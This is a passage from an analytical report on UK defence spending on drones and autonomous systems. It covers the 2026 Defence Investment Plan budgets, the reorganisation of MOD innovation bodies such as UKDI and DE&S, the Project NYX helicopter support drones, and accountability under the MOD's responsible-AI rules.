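| Royal Navy | Hybrid fleet (£1.3bn), autonomous minehunting (£1.1bn), drones for aircraft carriers (almost £250m), seabed warfare (£230m) | About £2.9bn |
| British Army | Cheap expendable systems (£400m, shared with commandos and special forces), Corvus surveillance drones (£310m), NYX armed drones (£220m), ground vehicles (£150m) | About £1.1bn |
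| Royal Air Force | Uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters (£300m) | £0.3bn |
| Shared or not assigned | Uncrewed Systems Centre (£310m), one-way attack drones (£210m), air-launched drones and other payloads (£50m) | About £0.6bn |

These come to about £4.8 billion. The MOD gives no price for some other items, including a new Uncrewed Systems Taskforce and underwater drone payloads developed with Australia and the United States.

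The Navy's large share is a little surprising, because the government introduced the announcement by citing Ukraine's use of 200,000 drones a month. Much of the naval money is for a small number of large vessels, and the £1.3 billion fleet will eventually include Common Combat Vessels, the warships that are to control the uncrewed vessels. The clearest sums for the cheap, expendable drones that have mattered most in Ukraine are the Army's £400 million and the £210 million for one-way attack drones.

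The MOD said in 2025 that more than £2 billion of the £4 billion for autonomy was new. It has given no equivalent figure for the 2026 package. It calls the £310 million for Corvus new investment, but the £1.1 billion for minehunting pays for the next phase of an existing programme.

### A late plan and its cost to firms

The Defence Investment Plan (DIP) was due in autumn 2025. The National Audit Office found in *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan* that it took longer because the government as a whole struggled to fit rising costs within the available budget. John Healey resigned as Defence Secretary in June 2026. By the middle of that month, several people had left the government in protest at the plan's funding, according to *UK does not have the money to 'fix' the DIP* (Thomas, 2026).

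Dan Jarvis replaced Healey, spent two weeks revising the plan and moved a further £1 billion within it. The government published the plan on 30 June. It covers £298 billion of spending over four years, £15 billion more than the MOD had expected from the 2025 Spending Review. Jarvis told the Commons in his *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* that ministers had asked every department for 1% of its capital budget, and taken more from roads and energy, to help pay for the increase.

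While they waited, companies had little idea what the MOD would buy. The trade association techUK (2026) surveyed its members in May and found that almost half were still waiting for a contract extension that the MOD should have settled by the end of March. A large contractor can usually keep paying its staff during such a delay, but a company with twenty employees and one defence customer may have to lay people off or move to civilian work. The MOD then loses the kind of supplier the pledge is supposed to attract.

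The survey is limited because techUK represents firms that want more defence contracts, its members include large companies as well as small ones, and it did not report how many responses it received. Besides the missing plan, techUK blamed the delay on a shortage of commercial officers. In a separate analysis of the plan, it added that the MOD's reorganisation had left decision-making posts unfilled.

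However, the Public Accounts Committee reached a similar conclusion from its own inquiry. In its June report, it found that the delay was damaging the industrial base, especially smaller firms (Beyond the Vote, *Fifth Report*, 2026). It also warned that the lack of a credible plan was raising costs and weakening Britain's standing with its allies (Public Finance, *Military spending plan delays undermine credibility with allies, PAC warns*, 2026).

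When a peer asked in January 2026 what effect the delay was having on industry, the defence minister Lord Coaker replied that "delivery continues" and cited more than 1,000 major contracts signed since July 2024, as Parallel Parliament records. That shows the MOD had not stopped buying, but it is weak evidence of how small firms were faring, since most of their work probably does not come through major contracts.

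### Affordability and the money after 2030

The October 2026 Budget settled the immediate funding. In *Budget* (2026), Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, who chairs the Defence Committee, welcomed the plan being "fully funded", which means that the Treasury will provide the money the MOD asked for. Whether that money is enough will depend on what the equipment costs.

The National Audit Office reported on that risk in November. It thought the plan was a sound foundation for carrying out the SDR, and said the process had produced better cost estimates and more flexibility for later decisions. But it concluded that the MOD had not yet worked out how to deal with future cost pressures, and would need to make clear decisions about them within the first four years.

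Figures in the plan's annex suggest that the budget is tight. The MOD is counting on £10.7 billion of efficiency savings by 2030, and it classes the plans for about £8.4 billion of them as less mature. It has also set aside almost £5 billion for inflation and overruns, but none of the capital part of that reserve is available in 2026-27. If a warship costs more than expected this year, the MOD will have to take the money from something else. New technology projects are exposed because many are not yet under contract, so cancelling them costs less. The 10% pledge gives them some protection, but the MOD plans to spend 12%, so it could cut about £350 million from novel spending in 2026-27 and still meet the pledge.

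The auditors also found too little detail about spending after 2030 and warned of a "bow wave", according to Aviation Week's *UK Defense Plans Lack Detail After 2030, Auditors Warn*. A bow wave builds up when a department keeps deferring costs until they fall due together.

The lack of detail is partly deliberate. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) left some of its money for 2030 to 2035 unallocated because it expects "to buy technology that has not yet been developed or invented". Earlier plans committed funds so far ahead that they left little room for anything new. The MOD now says it will start work on a new capability only when it can show that the whole programme is affordable. It has still set minimum sums for some areas, such as £32 billion for maritime capabilities and £13 billion for science, innovation and technology.

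This argument works well for drones, because anyone who had fixed a detailed drone budget in 2020 for 2026 would have bought the wrong things. It is much weaker for ships, which take years to design and build. The MOD wants at least six Common Combat Vessels in the 2030s and will start retiring the destroyers they help to replace in 2035. Shipyards therefore need to know well before 2030 how many ships the MOD will order and what it can pay.

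The size of the later budget is also undecided. The government has promised to raise defence spending to 3% of GDP in the next Parliament, but it has left decisions about how to reach that figure to the 2027 spending review.

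## Who buys autonomous systems now?

More than one body buys autonomous systems for the MOD. UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), launched in July 2025, pays for many of the prototypes. The former DE&S teams still run most large purchases and look after equipment in service. Both now belong to the NAD Group but have different budgets, so a drone that works as a prototype still needs a second source of money before the forces get it in useful numbers.

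### How DE&S lost its innovation team

The MOD formed UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) from several organisations that had been looking for new technology separately. According to UKDI's *A new era for Defence Innovation*, they included the Defence Innovation Unit, the innovation hubs of the Front Line Commands, and the Defence and Security Accelerator, which had spent nine years building links with companies and universities. The fourth was Future Capability Innovation, DE&S's in-house team for early-stage technology.

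Official records do not clearly show the transfer. Defence Equipment & Support's accounts for 2025-26 record no transfer of functions out of the agency, and a November 2025 procurement notice for a UKDI project still named DE&S as the buyer. Most likely, the team began working for UKDI while DE&S still provided the legal authority to sign contracts. The accounts may also count only formal transfers between public bodies, and this was not one.

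UKDI has a budget of at least £400 million a year. The MOD has ring-fenced it, so officials cannot use it to cover other costs, such as an overspend on a frigate. The MOD now puts the total at £1.6 billion over four years. That is £400 million a year, so inflation will reduce what UKDI can buy unless the MOD adds to it.

Companies can approach UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) through themed competitions on problems the government has defined, or through an open call for ideas that meet no stated requirement. UKDI also lends money for later-stage development, and its Futures Lab assembles teams from industry and universities to work on problems that MOD staff bring to it. Firms need no previous defence experience, though most competitions require them to do the work in the UK.

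*Same, Same but Different?* (2025), a Royal United Services Institute commentary by Pia Hüsch and Linus Terhorst, sets out the arguments for and against giving this work to one organisation instead of several. Separate hubs can try different ideas with different suppliers. If the Army backs jammers against small drones and the Navy backs interceptors, the MOD pays twice but learns which works. A central body that settles on jammers early may commit all the forces to the wrong choice. The new body also needs expertise that other parts of the MOD may be reluctant to give up.

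The MOD's buying process rewards officials for avoiding risk, and a small hub has little power to change that. Hüsch and Terhorst thought a central organisation with more money would be better placed to press for new rules. Such an organisation also gives companies a single point of contact. Hüsch and Terhorst concluded that UKDI would have to tolerate some waste, letting hubs pursue their own ideas while it dealt with the problems they share.

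Their model was the US Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon set up in 2015 to work with technology companies. It aims to award prototype agreements in 60 to 90 days but takes 120 on average, longer than the three months that the MOD now allows for its fastest class of purchase.

### What UKDI bought first

In December 2025 the MOD announced that UKDI would invest more than £142 million in drones and counter-drone weapons in its first year. That is a little over a third of UKDI's annual budget. The table below lists the projects priced in the MOD's *Rapid £140 million boost for drone and counter-drone tech*.

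| Project | UKDI funding |
|---|---|
| Excalibur, an uncrewed submarine for the Royal Navy | Over £25m |
| Laser weapons to complement DragonFire | £20m |
| An air-launched drone to work with other aircraft | £12m |
| A full-sized uncrewed helicopter for the Royal Navy | £7.5m |
| Prototype drones to support Army helicopters | £5m |

These add up to about £70 million, or half the total. The MOD also said that around £30 million would go on counter-drone technology, which may include some or all of the £20 million for lasers. That leaves between £42 million and £62 million unexplained.

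The recipients included 20 small and medium-sized British firms, 11 "micro" firms and two academic institutions. Many of the companies are anonymous. The MOD did not say how much went to each type of recipient, so a large contractor could have received most of the money even if most recipients were small firms.

Some of this work began before UKDI opened. The helicopter, identified as Proteus in *UKDI to invest GBP142 million in unmanned systems* (Rozouvan, 2025), was already in flight trials five months after the opening, and nobody could design and build a full-sized helicopter in that time. UKDI deserves credit for continuing to fund such projects, but they are little evidence of how fast it can start new ones.

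By June 2026 the MOD was describing the £142 million as money "to scale up production". Most of the priced projects are prototypes or development work, so the December description is probably more accurate.

### The bodies added in 2026

The MOD opened its Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon on 12 June 2026, in a 545,000-square-foot building on the site of a former Honda factory. The centre will be the UK's focal point for developing and testing drones and will help to field new technology in weeks, according to the MOD's *Europe's largest drone testing centre opens in Swindon to boost defence innovation*. Swindon Borough Council's *Swindon cements reputation as UK's autonomous systems powerhouse* describes it as an indoor centre that will also certify drones.

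At the opening, the MOD said it had spent over £450 million on uncrewed systems since July 2024, including £300 million on research and development. That is roughly £235 million a year. The £5 billion plan for drones and autonomy averages about five times as much. The two figures may not cover exactly the same spending, but the teams that buy these systems face a steep increase in work.

Later that month the government announced an Uncrewed Systems Taskforce to "rapidly develop and field new autonomous capabilities with industry". *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces* describes it in one sentence and mentions no leader, budget or power to sign contracts. Its purpose is hard to distinguish from the Swindon centre's and overlaps with UKDI's. The MOD had started adding new innovation bodies a year after merging its existing ones to reduce duplication.

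The MOD has since put most of these bodies under one official. On 28 October 2026 it named Anthony Reeves as its first Director General Innovation, according to EconoTimes' *UK Names Anthony Reeves to Lead National Armaments Innovation Area* (2026). Reeves, a former infantry officer, joined from the consultancy Deloitte and had also worked at Microsoft. His area has about 4,800 staff and brings together UKDI, the Swindon centre, the Defence Investment Unit and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research organisation, but the taskforce was not listed among them.

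Reeves oversees UKDI's £1.6 billion and supports another £2.1 billion of spending on core science and technology. The Ministry of Defence had earlier advertised, in *Director General UK Defence Innovation*, for a director general of UKDI alone, who would be the "single point of accountability" for defence innovation. Reeves's job appears to be a wider version of that post. He was appointed almost four months after UKDI was due to be fully operational.

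Some AI purchases fall outside his area. The NAD Group's chief digital and information officer has teams working on the Defence AI Centre and Taskforce RAID, which is meant to get AI to the forces quickly. The Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* also mentions £100 million for software that helps people make decisions. A program that recommends targets to a headquarters could therefore come from the digital teams, while the drone that finds those targets comes through UKDI.

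The table below shows the usual division of work for an uncrewed system.

| Stage | Who does the work | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Dstl and UKDI | Core science budget and UKDI's ring-fence |
| Prototype | UKDI, with testing at Swindon | Mainly UKDI's ring-fence |
| Quantity purchase | National Armaments Plans and Portfolios chooses; National Armaments Materiel buys | The NAD Group's investment budget |
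| Long-term support | National Armaments Materiel, with Logistics and Support | The equipment support budget |

### Project NYX, from prototype to fleet

Under Project NYX, the Army is trying to obtain drones that can fly with its Apache attack helicopters. The drones are meant to scout, find targets, jam enemy electronics and carry out strikes. The Apache crew would give a drone a task without steering it, an approach the MOD calls "commanded not controlled". A human would still make every decision to use weapons.

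The MOD asked companies in August 2025 what technology they had available, according to the defence trade news service DSEI Gateway, which put the value of the later competition at about £100 million. The formal notice, published on 4 November, announced NYX on behalf of UKDI, but Defence Equipment & Support's *Land Autonomous Collaborative Platform* (2025) names DE&S as the buyer. FlightGlobal reported that money for the concept stage would come through UKDI. The MOD ran the competition outside the Procurement Act 2023, the main law on public purchasing, according to a copy of the notice in Stotles' *Land Autonomous Collaborative Platform*.

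Seven companies went forward to submit designs for the NYX helicopter support drones in January 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence (MOD)'s *Futuristic helicopter drones programme advances*. In May the MOD offered contracts worth £10 million in total to four of them: Anduril, BAE Systems, Tekever and Thales. The MOD's *British-based firms lead the way for Apache helicopter support drones* describes NYX as an Army project with UKDI as its "delivery agent", providing commercial, engineering and safety expertise.

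The MOD chose the four firms two months later than planned, according to Shephard Media's *British Army's Project Nyx progress reflects MoD investment in autonomous system*, but still went from the November notice to contracts in only about six months. That is slower than the American average of 120 days, but an armed aircraft is harder to specify than most of the commercial technology that the US unit buys. Paying four firms for rival designs also keeps some of the variety that Hüsch and Terhorst feared a central body would lose.

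The MOD planned to choose up to two of the four in autumn 2026 to build prototypes. In November 2025, Defence Equipment & Support estimated that the contract would run until March 2028, with a possible extension to September. Shephard Media forecasts a production order worth US$205 million in 2028.

In May the MOD said it aimed to field an operational version by 2030 if the prototypes succeeded. At the end of June it said "up to 24" drones would be operational by then, and left out the condition. If the prototype work lasts until March 2028, the MOD will have less than three years to order the aircraft, build them, prove them safe and train crews. An extension to September would shorten that by six months.

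Neither announcement named the body that will buy the 24 aircraft. Under the group's new structure, Plans and Portfolios should decide whether to proceed and National Armaments Materiel should place the order. The project would then pass from UKDI to a different team at its most expensive stage. UKDI's engineers will know why the winning design works and where it is weak, and the MOD could lose much of that knowledge if none of them move with the project.

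### Where a prototype could stall

The Defence Investment Plan sets aside £220 million for NYX over four years. The competition's estimated value and Shephard's production forecast total about £255 million at late-2025 exchange rates. The gap of about £35 million is modest, and some of the payments could fall after March 2030.

Other large prototypes could also lead to purchases. The Navy intends to buy extra-large uncrewed submarines like Excalibur, and the plan includes £490 million for directed energy weapons.

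A project from UKDI's open call is at much greater risk, because UKDI accepts ideas there even if nobody in defence has asked for them, and a successful project may have no budget to move to. Suppose a company with fifteen employees builds a small drone that finds buried mines. UKDI pays £1 million for a prototype, the trials go well, and the Army wants 500 drones for a total of £40 million. Buying them would take a tenth of UKDI's annual budget. UKDI could afford a few orders like this, but each would leave it with less money for the next round of prototypes.

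Plans and Portfolios could pay instead, but it would probably have to cut something from a spending plan that already runs to 2030. The company would have no orders while officials decided, and could run out of money even if it had won every trial. Hüsch and Terhorst note that defence projects can take five or six years from bid to delivery, longer than start-ups' usual funding cycles.

The reform has made this problem easier to solve. When the commands held the equipment budget, an innovation team had to persuade one of them to give up something else. Pearce is now responsible for the prototypes and the main investment budget. A bulk order for a new kind of drone should also count towards the 10% pledge. But the ring-fence protects only the money for innovation, so Pearce would still need to set aside some of the investment budget each year for successes that nobody had predicted.

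### What the former DE&S teams still do

DE&S still buys autonomous systems despite losing Future Capability Innovation. According to its 2025-26 report, it delivered StormShroud, a drone that jams enemy radar to protect RAF fighters, in under six months. The report describes the fleet as already in operation, but the government said in June 2026 that it would bring StormShroud into service "this year". The RAF may have been using the first aircraft before formally accepting the whole system. Either way, DE&S could buy a new drone quickly without UKDI's methods, at least when the requirement was urgent and the technology was nearly ready.

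DE&S's experience of buying drones in bulk comes mainly from supplying Ukraine. It reports that it has delivered over 55,000 uncrewed land, sea and air systems since 2022. The figure covers only what DE&S supplied, so Britain's total could be higher. A cheap quadcopter and a large naval drone each count as one system, so the figure is a poor guide to value.

Four years of deliveries, or 55,000 drones, would last roughly eight days at Ukraine's rate of about 200,000 a month. But 55,000 is still far more than any UKDI prototype project involves. The people who know how to order, check and ship drones by the thousand are probably in National Armaments Materiel.

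The former DE&S teams also run the large conventional programmes, including frigates, tanks and a £453.5 million order for 40 fighter radars. Many autonomous systems will depend on these programmes. A drone that escorts a Typhoon has to exchange data with it, so a late change to the aircraft can delay the drone too.

Testing is another shared task. In 2025-26 DE&S awarded QinetiQ a £1.5 billion contract extension covering 16 ranges and test facilities. An indoor centre in Swindon is useful for testing small drones, but lasers and armed aircraft need an open range.

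Before the forces use a system, the MOD needs a safety case, which is a structured body of evidence that the system is safe. DE&S selected 122 platforms and weapons whose safety cases it would improve, and the number assessed to the required standard rose from 43 to 117 during 2025-26. This is a large improvement in the evidence, but it does not by itself show that the equipment became safer. Safety cases are harder to make for autonomous systems because engineers have to predict what the software will do in situations nobody has tested.

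### Who answers for the AI

Teams that buy equipment containing AI must also follow the MOD's rules on dependable AI, issued in 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). The rules cover a system from planning to disposal. They require teams to assess ethical and safety risks, show that the system performs reliably in its intended use, and make clear who is responsible for it. Riskier projects need approval at a higher level. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI.

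For NYX, a team would need to show that the Apache crew understand what the drone is likely to do and can stop it. Promising that a human will authorise each strike is only part of this, because the drone's software also influences the decision if it chooses which targets to show a busy pilot.

These duties are harder to follow when a project changes hands. UKDI may gather the evidence for a prototype that flies a few times over a test range, while National Armaments Materiel buys a later version with new software for use in war. Much of the original evidence may no longer apply, and the new team will have to know what to gather again.

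Hamilton, the last interim chief executive of DE&S, was confident that staff had properly handed over "key responsibilities" before the full merger in April 2026. His examples were duty holding (personal responsibility for the safety of an activity), risk management and financial delegations. He did not mention the AI roles. Staff may have transferred these too, but it is unclear from his account whether DE&S's senior officer for responsible AI has a direct successor, or whether one person now covers the whole NAD Group.
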